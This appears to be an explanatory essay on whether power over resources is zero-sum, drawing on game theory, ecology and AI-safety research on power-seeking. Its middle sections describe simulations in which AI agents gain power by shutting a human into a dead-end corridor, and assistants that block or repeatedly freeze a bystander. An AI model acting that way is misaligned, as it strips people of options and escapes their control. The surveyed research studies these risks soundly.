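# Is power over resources zero-sum? How niches and frontiers let weaker agents persist beside stronger ones

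## What it means for power over resources to be zero-sum

A contest is zero-sum when one side can gain only what another side loses. In a poker game among friends, for example, one player's winnings are the other players' losses. People often talk about power in the same way, as if there were a fixed amount of it and a strong party could grow stronger only by taking power from a weak one. Whether this is true of power over resources such as land, energy or computing capacity matters to ecologists who study species that eat the same food, historians who study how states deal with the peoples at their edges, and AI researchers who study the prospect of humans living beside systems more capable than themselves.

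The term "zero-sum" comes from game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each party's result depends on what the others do. A game has players, actions each player can take, and a payoff for each player, which is a number representing how much that player values the outcome. In a constant-sum game, the payoffs add up to the same total whatever the players do. A zero-sum game is a constant-sum game in which that total is zero. Subtracting 10 from each of one player's payoffs turns a game that sums to 10 into a zero-sum game without changing any player's incentives.

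*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts strategic situations by how far the players' objectives agree. In common-interest games, all players rank the outcomes identically, like teammates who win or lose together. In constant-sum games, one player can gain only if others lose the same amount in total. Mixed-motive games fall between these, and the report puts virtually all real-world interactions of interest in this category. Two agents who want the same prize do not have a common interest if only one can win it, because their objectives are opposed.

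The classification also shows where waste is possible. Players in a mixed-motive game can end up with an outcome when another available outcome would have been better for one of them and no worse for the rest. Game theorists say that such an outcome lies off the Pareto frontier, and Hammond and colleagues call it conflict. It cannot happen in a constant-sum game, where every loss is somebody's gain. So even a bitter war is not constant-sum if it burns the harvest both armies wanted.

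### Stock, payoffs, power and rank

People discussing zero-sum power tend to conflate the stock of a resource, the payoffs agents get from it, their power, and their rank.

Rank is zero-sum by definition, because nobody can move up without somebody else moving down. The blog post *Three Notions of “Power”* describes the dominance rankings that observers find among animals, including humans. In such a ranking, if Bob backs down to Alice and Carol backs down to Bob, Carol also backs down to Alice. The post guesses that most people take dominance for the main form of power because the instinct is built in, and doubts that more capable agents would rely on it. If the guess is right, it would explain why people so readily assume that every kind of power is zero-sum. We can learn little from rank, though, about whether the animal at the bottom has enough to eat.

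The stock is how much of a resource there is. Many resources are rival, meaning that one agent's use takes them away from others. A litre of fuel and an hour on a processor are rival, but a mathematical proof is not, because copying it leaves the original in place. When people call a struggle zero-sum, they usually have in mind a rival resource in fixed supply. But a stock that is fixed today can grow later. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, mention solar panels, which take a good deal of energy to make and later return it. On a larger scale, Hamilton (2025), in *Scaling the human niche*, finds that industrial life has barely changed the energy a human body burns, while total energy use averaged about 3,600 watts per person across countries in 2014. National figures ranged from 200 watts in South Sudan to 26,000 in Qatar, so a stock can grow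 without being divided evenly.

Payoffs depend on what each agent wants. Suppose a stronger and a weaker agent divide 10 units of grain, each worth one point to whoever gets it. Now suppose they divide a valley in which the stronger agent wants only the river and the weaker one wants only the forest. Each part is worth 10 points to the agent who wants it and nothing to the other.

| Division | Stronger agent's payoff | Weaker agent's payoff | Total |
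|---|---|---|---|
| Grain: 5 units each | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Grain: 9 units to the stronger, 1 to the weaker | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Valley: river to the stronger, forest to the weaker | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Valley: everything to the stronger | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Valley: forest to the stronger, river to the weaker | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neither the pile of grain nor the valley can grow. But dividing the grain is a constant-sum game and dividing the valley is not, because the stronger agent gets nothing out of the forest.

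Suppose each additional unit of grain benefits an agent less than the one before, as is normal with food. The payoffs then no longer add up to a constant, because an even split produces more total benefit than a lopsided one. But the agents still compete for every unit, so interests can conflict even when the total isn't constant.

The other change is to the valley. Suppose the stronger agent discovers that it can make boats from timber, and that boats are worth 3 extra points on the river. If it takes everything, it now gets 13 points and the weaker agent gets 0, for a total of 13 when 20 was available. This game is far from zero-sum, but the weaker agent can still lose everything in it. A stronger agent that cares only about its own payoff will take the forest whenever doing so uses up less than 3 points, unless it can get the timber by trade for fewer points.

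Power is an agent's ability to achieve a wide range of possible goals from its current position. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) formalizes roughly this idea, and researchers can use formal measures of this kind to work out when one agent's gain in power reduces another's. An agent can gain power without increasing its payoff. In the original valley, before anyone thought of boats, the stronger agent would get no higher payoff from owning the forest, but it would have more power because it could take up any project that needed wood and would hold the one thing the other agent cares about. Agents may therefore still compete for power when a division of resources gives both what they currently want. Both can also gain power at once, for instance if a road gives them access to a market.

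It is also not always possible to say which of two agents has more power. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, proves that no ranking of options by power can be complete, at least for the notions of power that would be useful across most goals. For example, whether an agent with a river is more powerful than an agent with a forest may depend on what the agents are trying to do.

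Whether the valley is zero-sum therefore depends on what we are measuring. The amount of land is fixed, but the original payoffs are not opposed. Gains in power come partly at others' expense, and gains in rank come entirely at others' expense.

### Room to live and ways out

In the grain example, neither agent can look for grain elsewhere. A closed arena is a setting with fixed resources and no way out, such as a board game or an island without boats. The intuition that the strong must displace the weak comes largely from picturing the world as a closed arena.

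The more agents live off the same resources, the harder they squeeze each other. In ecology, a niche is the set of resources and conditions on which an agent or species can maintain itself. Hamilton recounts that Joseph Grinnell first defined the niche in 1917 and that ecologists have argued about it ever since. Eugene Odum called the niche an organism's "profession" and the habitat its "address". G. Evelyn Hutchinson gave the most exact definition. He pictured a space with one dimension for every condition that matters to the organism, such as temperature, moisture or the size of its food, and defined the niche as the region of that space in which the population can grow.

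Hutchinson also distinguished the fundamental niche, all the conditions an organism could tolerate if left alone, from the realized niche, the part that competitors and predators leave available to it. If a plant can grow on wet or dry soil but a rival crowds it out of the wet soil, its realized niche is dry soil only. The two agents with the grain have the same niche, whereas the niches in the valley do not overlap, at least until the boats arrive. Complete overlap is dangerous because, according to the principle of competitive exclusion, two species with identical niches cannot stably coexist. *Emergent Specialization in Learner Populations* (2026) borrows this principle from ecology to explain why learning programs specialise.

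Niches can also widen. Hamilton cites the McMurdo research station in Antarctica and the International Space Station, and concludes that any definition of the human niche depends on the date. A weaker agent benefits if it can learn to live on something new, but is worse off if the stronger agent learns to use resources it used to ignore.

A frontier (not to be confused with a Pareto frontier) consists of usable resources that no competitor yet holds and that an agent can reach with some effort. Ore on an asteroid is not a frontier for anyone without a spacecraft, nor is land that looks blank on a settler's map if people already live there.

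A refuge is a place or condition in which the stronger agent cannot or does not reach the weaker one, and it may be poor in resources. Red deer hinds and their fawns sometimes feed on the same pasture as the big stags but at hours when the stags are absent, which gives them a refuge in time. A frontier may be rich but unprotected, in which case it helps the weaker agent only until the stronger one arrives.

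Finally, an agent's outside option is what it would get if it left the relationship or the group. Suppose the stronger agent rules the whole valley and takes a share of whatever the weaker one produces, but the weaker one could earn 4 points by moving over the pass. If the weaker agent is free to go and cares only about its payoff, it will leave once staying is worth less than 4 points. To keep it there, the stronger agent has to let it keep at least 4 points or guard the pass. In a closed arena the weaker agent has nowhere else to go, so it has to take what it is given or fight.

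### What can happen to the weaker party

A weaker party facing a stronger one can meet three outcomes. In exclusion, the stronger party takes what the weaker one needs, and the weaker one disappears. In domination, the weaker party survives, but on terms that the stronger sets. In the third, the weaker party persists on its own terms, meaning that it keeps a living and the stronger does not decide how it lives.

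A stronger agent can exclude a weaker one without being hostile to it. If the river agent fells the forest for boats, the forest agent cannot survive, even if the river agent never considered it. A weaker agent can also persist without being equal. Suppose the weaker agent keeps getting 10 points from its forest while the stronger one's income grows from 10 to 1,000. The weaker agent's share of the total falls from half to about 1 per cent, but its own payoff stays the same. It has lost badly if we measure shares, but not if we measure survival. Which measure is right depends on whether the new wealth also gives the stronger agent the means and a reason to exploit the forest.

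The border between domination and persistence is harder to draw, and people disagree about how much it matters. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *what would power seeking misaligned agi actually do*, grants that a powerful AI might in effect farm humans, but argues that this need not be a catastrophe. It gives the example of Bengal cats, which domestication spared the constant search for food, and says it would seem odd to call them victims of a disaster. That may be right, but a pet cat eats when its owner decides, and only as long as the owner wants to keep it. Survival under domination can look like survival on one's own terms for a long time, but it depends on the stronger party not changing its mind.

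### Why the question arises for AI

Humans and AI systems may well want different things, like the agents in the valley, but they could still compete for resources. The main reason is instrumental convergence, the idea that certain intermediate goals are useful for almost any final goal. Tarsney, who credits the idea chiefly to Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom, gives staying alive as the most obvious example and adds resources, information, greater intelligence and keeping one's options open. Most of these are ways of having more power. The essay *rational agents have universal drives* (2013) gives the example of a robot that cares only about chess. It needs computing capacity to run on and could use money for chess books and tutors, so it has a reason to acquire more of both. It also has a reason to hurry, since whoever takes a resource first can keep others from using it. An agent that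 wants to win at chess and an agent that wants to cure cancer may therefore still compete for processors and electricity, just as the river agent came to want timber.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares formalize this. They divide the universe into regions and give an agent goals that concern only some of them. Suppose the agent can act in a region it doesn't care about in a way that yields new resources and replaces whatever it used up. It loses nothing by doing so, and it gains if the extra resources make a better plan possible elsewhere. They conclude that a powerful agent will leave humans alone only if its goals give some weight to the state of the region humans occupy (and perhaps not even then), and that it will trade only as long as it gains more by trading than by taking. But the model has a single decision-maker. It treats any people in a region only as part of how that region responds to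 the agent's actions, so the modeller has to specify what it takes to overcome their resistance.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to an earlier step in the argument. He distinguishes the claim that power would help an agent reach its goals from the claim that the agent will pursue power, and from the much stronger claim that it will do so to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would serve many of Thorstad's own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The comparison depends on the agent having such scruples, and he thinks the leading arguments have not shown that AI systems would lack them to a catastrophic degree. Tarsney takes a position between the two camps. He finds some truth in the claim that agents tend towards power, but expects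 it to be of rather little use in predicting behaviour, except where an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. That is a large exception for contests between very unequal parties.

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) sets aside the motives of individual agents and treats humans and AI as two populations. It examines how well AI must be aligned, roughly how far its conduct must suit human interests, for humans to survive as AI becomes increasingly abundant. In the model, natural selection may favour a level of alignment too low to sustain the human population.

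One objection is that the world may be large and varied enough for the strong and the weak to keep apart. Benson-Tilsen and Soares attribute a version of this to Frank Tipler, who held that resources are so plentiful that powerful agents will leave humanity alone. The Effective Altruism Forum essay argues at more length that unequal parties with conflicting goals mostly settle into cooperation, avoidance or indifference. Humans could probably come close to wiping out jellyfish, but it is easier to swim somewhere else. Rival companies usually look for new markets before they spend money on destroying one another, and an AI short of energy might likewise find a better way of collecting it and leave the existing grid alone. The essay argues that greater capability does not change this pattern, because it makes both avoidance and elimination easier.

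That last argument is right to compare the resources that the two courses take, but it gives no reason to think that avoidance will continue to take fewer. The appeal to nature is weaker than it looks, because counting the species that now live alongside humans leaves out those that no longer do. The essay concedes that indifference can be deadly. People pay as little attention to most rainforest insects as they do to plankton, and the insects have fared much worse because they live on land that people want to farm.

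## When one agent's power comes at another's expense

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, by Alexander Turner and colleagues, defines an agent's POWER as the best reward it can attain, averaged over the goals it might have. The capitals distinguish this formal measure from the everyday word.

Take an agent that makes a single choice. Each of its possible goals is a reward function r, which assigns a number to every action a. Then

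POWER = E[max r(a)]

where "max" picks the best action for a given goal and E averages over the goals, weighted by how likely each one is. The maximum comes before the average, so the agent gets to choose its action once it knows its goal. Suppose a traveller is equally likely to want timber or fish, and getting the right one is worth 1 point. Deep in a forest with no river, the traveller's POWER is 0.5, because only one of the two goals is within reach. At a camp between the forest and the river it is 1.

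For an agent that acts over many steps, the formula is longer:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here s is the agent's current situation and V is the highest total reward it can collect from there. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the value of later rewards. When γ is 0.1, a reward loses nine tenths of its value with each step of delay, so the agent is short-sighted. When γ is 0.99, the reward loses only a hundredth per step. Thorstad explains that the formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the current situation, because power should reflect only the ability to shape future states. The fraction in front keeps the result on the scale of a single step's reward.

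More options are useful on average. Tarsney proves that an agent with randomly generated final goals is more than 50 per cent likely to choose a path that makes a strictly larger set of outcomes available. The choice is not certain, because the extra options do not help with some goals.

### The constant-sum theorem

Jacob Stavrianos, in a research project that Turner mentored, extended POWER to settings with several agents. In his example of a team project, how well you can achieve your goals depends on your teammates. You have the most POWER if they carry out all your wishes and the least if they sabotage everything. Usually they pursue their own goals, which only partly agree with yours. A player's POWER therefore has to be defined relative to what the other players do.

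Stavrianos uses a Bayesian game, a game in which players have private information. Each player learns its type, which can stand for its goal. The players then choose actions at the same time, knowing how likely the various types are but not which ones the others have. Each player's reward can depend on its type as well as on everyone's actions. Write σ for the strategies that all the players follow. The POWER of player i is

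POWER(i, σ) = E[max f(t, a, σ₋ᵢ)]

where f is the reward that player i can expect from action a if its type is t and the others follow their strategies σ₋ᵢ. The maximum runs over the player's own actions and the average over its types. So POWER is how well the player could do if it answered the others' strategies in the best possible way.

In a constant-sum game, the players' rewards always add up to the same number, c. Stavrianos proves that the players' POWER then adds up to at least c, and to exactly c only at a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of strategies where no player can do better by changing only its own.

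The proof is short. A player's best action earns at least as much as the player's actual mix of actions, so each player's POWER is at least its actual expected reward. The actual rewards add up to c. Hence

sum of POWER ≥ sum of actual expected rewards = c

The two sums are equal only if no player's POWER exceeds what it actually gets. In that case every player plays a best response for every type it might have, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium in a Bayesian game.

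Matching pennies shows where the surplus comes from. Two players each show one side of a coin. The matcher gets 1 point if the sides match, the mismatcher gets 1 point if they differ, and the loser gets 0, so their points always add up to 1.

| Strategies | Matcher's POWER | Mismatcher's POWER | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always play heads | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Matcher always plays heads, mismatcher plays each side half the time | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
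| Both play each side half the time (equilibrium) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

If both always play heads, the matcher wins every round. But the mismatcher could win every round by switching to tails, so it also has a POWER of 1. In the middle row the matcher is still predictable. When it learns to mix heads and tails, its own POWER stays at 0.5 and the mismatcher's falls from 1 to 0.5. Playing better in this game lowers the opponent's POWER, because it leaves fewer mistakes to exploit, but doesn't raise the player's own.

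Some readers on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, were not persuaded that this is a good way to measure power. One of them objected that total POWER is greater the worse everybody plays, which comes close to claiming that everybody would be better off playing badly. In a constant-sum game that is plainly false. The reader suggested a "useful power" equal to each player's share of the total. Turner replied that this would force a quantity to be constant when it isn't, and that the formal result reflects something real about which our intuitions are wrong. (He had at first expected the sum to be constant himself.)

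Turner's reply holds if POWER means opportunity. Two players can each have the opportunity to win every round, even though they cannot both use it. But the reader's worry still matters in practice for a weaker party, because if its POWER depends on a stronger rival's mistakes, it will lose that POWER as soon as the rival learns to avoid them.

One could instead measure what a player can enforce against everybody else's best efforts. Turner considered this early on and dropped it, but *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) uses a measure of this kind for a human who takes advice from an AI. It measures how much the human can guarantee for each possible goal, without averaging over goals. In matching pennies, each player can guarantee 0.5 by choosing heads or tails at random, whatever their habits, so the guaranteed amounts always add up to 1, which would satisfy the objector.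 The drawback is that a worst-case measure counts harm that a stronger agent could do even when it has no reason to. In the valley where the stronger agent wants only the river, the weaker agent can guarantee itself nothing, because the stronger could seize the forest. Yet the weaker agent keeps its 10 points for as long as the stronger has no use for timber.

The theorem is also narrower than the claim that one agent's power comes at another's expense. In a two-player constant-sum game, each player gets the same expected reward at every equilibrium, so two skilled players cannot take POWER from each other unless the game changes. Suppose two agents can each secure 5 of 10 units of grain. If one then acquires the only cart and can secure 9, the other's POWER at equilibrium drops from 5 to 1. But if the cart also gives access to a second field with 10 more units, the constant rises to 20,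 and the theorem does not imply that the agent without a cart loses POWER.

Turner points to another omission, the advantage of committing first. In the game of Chicken, two drivers race towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. A driver who visibly tears off the steering wheel has fewer options, but the other driver now has to swerve.

### From opposed goals to merely different ones

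Few real agents have exactly opposed goals. Stavrianos suspected that if all players have identical rewards, their total POWER equals the sum of what each could get in the best case. Games would then fall on a spectrum from shared goals and plentiful POWER to opposed goals and scarce POWER. He did not prove this conjecture, and he left open how to measure positions in between.

Even agents with identical goals can lack power if they fail to coordinate. Suppose two friends want to meet, and meeting is worth 2 points to each at the café, 1 point to each at the station, and nothing if they miss each other. If both usually go to the station, neither can do better by going to the café alone, so they are in an equilibrium where each has a POWER of 1, although the best case is 2.

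Stavrianos and Turner wanted a formal basis for Turner's Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture, which rests on the intuition that most agents will fight over resources once they become sufficiently advanced, even if they didn't before. The theorem fits part of this intuition, because as players improve and come closer to equilibrium, the slack created by mistakes disappears and POWER becomes scarce. But the theorem assumes that the players' goals are opposed, whereas the conjecture requires conflict to arise between agents whose goals are merely different. How often that happens depends on the environment, and a proof about constant-sum games can't settle it.

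### A human and an AI in a maze

Edouard Harris and Simon Suo looked for such conflict by simulating two agents on small grids, one standing for a human and the other for a powerful AI (Harris and simonsdsuo, 2022, *Instrumental convergence*).

The researchers computed POWER in three stages. First, the human learned the best behaviour for each of many randomly drawn goals while the AI moved at random, as if it hadn't been built yet. They then froze the human's behaviour and let the AI learn the best response to it for each of its own goals. They did this because they assumed an AI would learn so much faster than people that human behaviour would be effectively fixed. Finally, they calculated each agent's expected future reward from every pair of positions, averaged over the goals.

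Harris and Suo compared two extremes on a three-by-three grid. When the agents always had the same goal, the positions that were good for one were equally good for the other. The human's POWER was even slightly higher with the AI in the centre and the human in a corner (0.9206) than the other way round (0.9139), because the AI made better use of the central position on behalf of both. When the goals were unrelated, the correlation between the two agents' POWER across positions was about −0.5, on a scale from 1, where their POWER rises and falls together, to −1, where one always rises as the other falls. Harris and Suo call this negative correlation "instrumental misalignment-by-default".

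They also tested intermediate cases, in which the two agents' goals were identical some of the time and unrelated the rest. The correlation between the agents' POWER stayed negative until the correlation between their goals reached about 0.2. This partly answers the question that Stavrianos left open, though the figure depends on how one mixes the goals.

The larger experiment used a maze of 31 cells, with corridors, junctions and dead ends. The agents' goals were always unrelated. In one version the agents could pass through each other, and in another they could not occupy the same cell, so one could block the other.

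| Correlation between human and AI POWER | Agents can pass through each other | Agents can block each other |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted agents (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted agents (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

Blocking made the short-sighted agents less opposed, because each lost options when the other stood next to it and both did better at a distance. It made far-sighted agents more opposed. The maze had a dead-end corridor in one corner, and the AI's POWER was highest when the human was inside it and the AI was close enough to shut it in. The human's POWER was low in those same positions. The AI therefore gained by closing an exit, as rulers have also done to hold on to their subjects. An AI that plans only a few steps ahead gains little from trapping the human, and the advantage appeared rather abruptly once γ rose above about 0.9, which surprised the researchers.

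A negative correlation shows that one agent's POWER tends to fall as the other's rises, but not by how much. In two positions that Harris and Suo compare, the short-sighted human's POWER was 0.680 with the AI in a corridor and 0.653 with the AI at a junction. For comparison, an agent wandering at random would collect 0.5 per step on average, with rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1. The human lost only a small part of its POWER when the AI had more options.

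According to a footnote, each agent's reward depended on both agents' positions, so whenever the AI moved, the human faced a completely different set of rewards. The agents therefore affected each other even though their goals were unrelated. If each agent's reward had depended only on its own position, and the agents could pass through each other, neither could have affected the other, and the correlation across all 961 pairs of positions would have been exactly zero. The correlations of −0.54 and −0.32 therefore don't show that a river agent and a forest agent must come into conflict. The blocking experiments are better evidence for that kind of conflict, because an agent in a corridor can be in the other's way whatever either of them wants.

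Harris and Suo describe their results as existence proofs drawn from anecdotal examples, and note that real-world rewards are sparser and less even than theirs. Another limitation is that the human in the maze keeps following habits it learned before the AI arrived, so its low POWER partly reflects its inability to change them. Stavrianos, by contrast, measures how well a player could do by responding to the others as well as possible.

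### Helping one person at another's expense

A stronger agent can also take power from a weaker one while helping somebody else. The main evidence uses empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's own actions determine its future states. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv defined it in 2005 as the channel capacity between actions and later states, which is the most information that the agent's choice of action can carry about where it ends up. A person who can choose among four doors, each leading to a different room, has 2 bits of empowerment, but has none if a guard takes them to the same room whichever door they choose.

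Empowerment needs no list of goals, so it is convenient for an AI that does not know what people want. But it can give odd results. Compare a choice between two certain outcomes with a choice between two coin tosses that have four different possible outcomes between them. Empowerment is 1 bit in both cases, because the outcome reveals which option the person chose. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) proposes a measure based on reaching goals, which counts the choice between certain outcomes as more power. With the parameter value that Heitzig and Potham (2026) recommend for a closely related measure in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, the choice between certain outcomes is worth 1 bit and the choice between coin tosses is worth 0.

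*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) uses empowerment to study how helping one person affects a bystander. Its test suite, Disempower-Grid, places a user, a bystander and an AI assistant on a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each walk towards a goal, and when one of them reaches it, a new goal appears elsewhere. Only the assistant learns, and its training doesn't take the bystander's interests into account. In some runs it learned to maximise the user's empowerment, measured as the information that the user's actions actually carry about the state three steps ahead. In others it inferred the user's goal and helped the user reach it.

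After training, the researchers compared the bystander's empowerment with what it would have been beside an assistant that acted at random. If the bystander's empowerment was lower after training, they counted the layout as disempowerment. They generated 400 layouts, 100 for each of four kinds of assistant.

| What the assistant can do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
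|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The assistants harmed the bystander in different ways. One that could only push boxes sometimes shoved them towards the bystander's goal, could not pull them back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the run. One that could also pull built a narrow gap and stood in it. Another left a bystander trapped in a corner because the user's goal never appeared there. An assistant that could freeze the bystander did so repeatedly when the bystander tried to move near the user.

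More capability did not always mean more harm. When the assistant maximised the user's empowerment, the rate fell from 56 to 31 per cent once it could move any box from anywhere. Yang and colleagues suggest that such an assistant has more ways to help the user and is less likely to get in the bystander's way. The option to freeze the bystander had opposite effects under the two objectives. Their explanation is that the bystander's movements interfere with an assistant pursuing the user's goal, and freezing the bystander removes that interference. The user's empowerment is already calculated as if the bystander moved at random, so an assistant maximising it gains less from freezing the bystander. The choice of objective made no significant difference for the two assistants that could only move boxes next to them, but it did matter for stronger assistants.

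The range from 27 to 96 per cent is the share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment, not the size of the loss. The paper counts any drop, however small, so an assistant with no real effect on the bystander could fail the test in about half of the layouts through random error in the estimates. By that standard 96 per cent is striking and 27 per cent is, if anything, reassuring, since the bystander did at least as well as beside a random assistant in nearly three quarters of the layouts. The experiment does establish that the same layouts can be safe or harmful depending on the assistant's objective. A narrow passage allows one agent to gain at another's expense only if the stronger agent uses it that way.

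To protect the bystander, Yang and colleagues also tried having the assistant maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tested this on 110 further layouts, in 106 of which the assistant designed to help only the user had disempowered the bystander. The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander collected more reward and the user collected less, so some of the user's earlier advantage had come at the bystander's expense, and protecting the bystander meant giving up part of it. Someone also has to decide how much weight each person gets, and with many bystanders the assistant would need to know what every one of them can do.

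### When the weaker agent can respond

The maze and Disempower-Grid are both tiny closed arenas where the weaker agent follows a fixed policy. A bystander whose path is blocked keeps trying it. It cannot learn to avoid the assistant, bargain with it or switch to another resource. Yang and colleagues list adaptive bystanders as future work. Results from such arenas are therefore best read as showing what happens to a weaker agent that can neither leave nor adapt.

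Some newer research lets both sides adjust. *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026) simulates humans and AIs learning against each other. The simulated humans follow prospect theory, a psychological model of how people weigh gains, losses and risks. The study looks for competitive advantages but does not measure POWER.

In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) calculate empowerment for several agents at once. They treat the other agents' actions as noise in the channel between an agent's actions and its future, and look for a Nash equilibrium in which each agent does as well as it can given the noise the others create. When an agent picks its actual move, though, it assumes the others do nothing at that moment, which limits its foresight.

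In the smallest experiment, an elastic tendon ties the tips of two pendulums together. Each agent can twist only its own pendulum, and it has the most control over its angle when the pendulum stands upright. If one agent was much stronger, it tended to swing up, stay there and hold the weaker one down through the tendon. If their strengths were similar, both could stand upright together, but each then usually had less empowerment than a dominant agent has when it stands alone, so a strong agent loses some empowerment by sharing. When the stronger agent worked to raise the weaker one's empowerment, the weaker one stood upright in cases where it could not have done so by itself. Neither agent's behaviour was fixed, but the weaker one could never get away from the tendon, and whether it stood upright depended on the gap in strength and on the stronger agent's objective.

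A weaker agent may be able to protect itself by giving up some reward. *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (Li and Dennis, 2023) defines one agent's power over another as the reward it could take away by acting with hostile intent for a single step. In one of the paper's games, two players earn 3 points each if both play the open move, but either could then attack and leave the other with nothing. A player can instead choose a guarded move, which earns 2 points whatever the other does. If λ is the weight a player puts on avoiding exposure, the open move is worth 3 − 3λ to it and the guarded move is worth 2, so it should guard itself when λ is above one third. If both players do so, each gives up a point and both lose their power over each other, so power over others is not zero-sum here either. This protection depends on having a guarded move, which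 the human shut in the corridor did not have.

Heitzig and Potham ask what the stronger agent, an AI, should aim for if it is to preserve human power. Their model lets people adapt to the AI's past actions and gives most weight to those with the least power. For example, if four people each start with one bit of choice and the model's inequality parameter is set to 2, no gain to three of them can make up for taking away the fourth person's only bit. An AI with this aim would usually split resources equally between two people. It would give one person more only if power grew much more than proportionally with resources. Heitzig and Potham expect that the AI might still gain more power than the people it serves. If it did research and shared the findings, some might be useful only to the AI, so everyone's power would grow but the gap would widen. Heitzig and Potham draw these conclusions from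 theory and simple examples, and they call for independent attempts to break the approach.

Shah and colleagues' other experiment gives the agents more room. It simulates a flock of 125 agents moving across a plane. Under the usual flocking rules, each agent turns towards the average direction of its neighbours, and soon they all move the same way and lose most of their individual control over their headings. When each agent instead maximises its own empowerment, meaning control over its own heading, the flock forms two streams moving in opposite directions, and average empowerment stays much higher. The total amount of control is therefore not fixed, even when each agent pursues only its own.

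The influence of one agent's actions on another's future was roughly 700 times weaker in the second-nearest distance band than in the nearest, and practically nil beyond that. Agents far enough apart barely affect each other's power, whatever their goals. But the flock's members are equally strong, do not eat, and gain nothing by following one another.

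## When a weaker competitor survives on shared resources

Species that live on the same food can harm each other without meeting, because each eats what the other needs. The Soviet biologist Georgy Gause, in *The Struggle for Existence* (1934), tested whether two such species could live together for long. He put 20 individuals each of *Paramecium aurelia* and *Paramecium caudatum*, two single-celled organisms that eat bacteria, into tubes holding 5 cubic centimetres of salt water. Every day he removed a tenth of the population to count it, replaced the liquid, and added the same amount of fresh bacteria each time.

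Both populations grew at first because some food was still unclaimed. *P. aurelia* reached a volume of 105 units when it lived alone and *P. caudatum* reached 64, so Gause estimated that a unit of *P. caudatum* ate as much as 1.64 units of *P. aurelia*. In one series of mixed tubes, the shared growth lasted until the fifth day, when the tubes held about 65 units of *P. aurelia* and 25 of *P. caudatum*. Together these ate as much as 106 units of *P. aurelia*, so all the food was in use, and from then on one species could grow only at the other's expense. *P. aurelia* recovered faster from each daily removal, took over a little more of the food each time, and eventually displaced *P. caudatum* entirely.

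In competitive exclusion, even a small advantage, if it lasts, is enough for one species to eliminate another with the same niche. But which species is weaker can depend on the conditions. The bacteria in Gause's tubes gave off waste that slowed *P. caudatum*. Without those bacteria, *P. caudatum* multiplied faster than *P. aurelia*, although *P. aurelia* still tolerated waste better.

In *The Principles of Biocoenology*, Gause describes how *P. aurelia* lived alongside a third species, *Paramecium bursaria*, in tubes where bacteria floated in the upper layer and yeast settled on the bottom. *P. aurelia* fed more on the bacteria and *P. bursaria* fed more on the yeast, though both could live anywhere in the tube. The mixture was stable, and if Gause added too many of one species, the populations usually returned to their earlier proportions.

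The yeast may be only part of the explanation. *P. bursaria* carries green algae inside its body. *Ingredients for protist coexistence* reports an experiment in which *P. bursaria* competed with either of two other bacteria-eaters, both with its algae and after their removal. The competitors coexisted when the algae were present, but one excluded the other when they were absent. The algae seem to feed their host, giving it a food source that its competitors cannot use.

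### How much overlap is too much

Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra developed the standard equations for competition between two species in the 1920s and 1930s:

dN₁/dt = r₁N₁(K₁ − N₁ − α₁₂N₂) / K₁

dN₂/dt = r₂N₂(K₂ − N₂ − α₂₁N₁) / K₂

The left-hand sides are the rates at which the two populations, N₁ and N₂, change. Each r is how fast a species multiplies when it has plenty of room, and each K is its carrying capacity, the number that can live in the place without the competitor. The competition coefficient α₁₂ is the harm one individual of species 2 does to species 1, relative to the harm one more individual of species 1 would do. At 0, species 2 does not affect species 1, and at 1, an individual of species 2 takes up as much room as one of species 1's own members.

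Gause's work with yeast shows that a competition coefficient can reflect a measurable physical effect. He grew two yeasts that stopped growing once the alcohol they produced had built up. With oxygen, one produced 1.25 times as much alcohol per unit of volume as the other, so each unit of it should have limited growth as much as 1.25 units of its competitor. The coefficient calculated from the growth of the mixed cultures was also 1.25. Without oxygen, the agreement was worse, as the coefficient expected from alcohol production was about 2.1 and the one calculated from the growth curves was about 3.1. Gause suspected that other waste products were also inhibiting growth.

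Suppose the stronger species has a carrying capacity of 100, the weaker one has 80, and both competition coefficients are 0.6. To find out whether the weaker species can persist, imagine a few of its members arriving where 100 of the stronger already live. The residents take up 0.6 × 100 = 60 of the weaker species' 80 places. That leaves 20, so the newcomers multiply. Both populations stop changing when

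N₁ + 0.6N₂ = 100 and N₂ + 0.6N₁ = 80,

which gives about 81 of the stronger species and 31 of the weaker. If the coefficients are 0.9 instead, the residents take up 90 places when the weaker species has only 80. It declines even when it is rare, and it disappears.

| Both competition coefficients | Stronger species | Weaker species | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 80 | 180 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 40 | 120 |
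| 0.6 | 81 | 31 | 112 |
| 0.7 | 86 | 20 | 106 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

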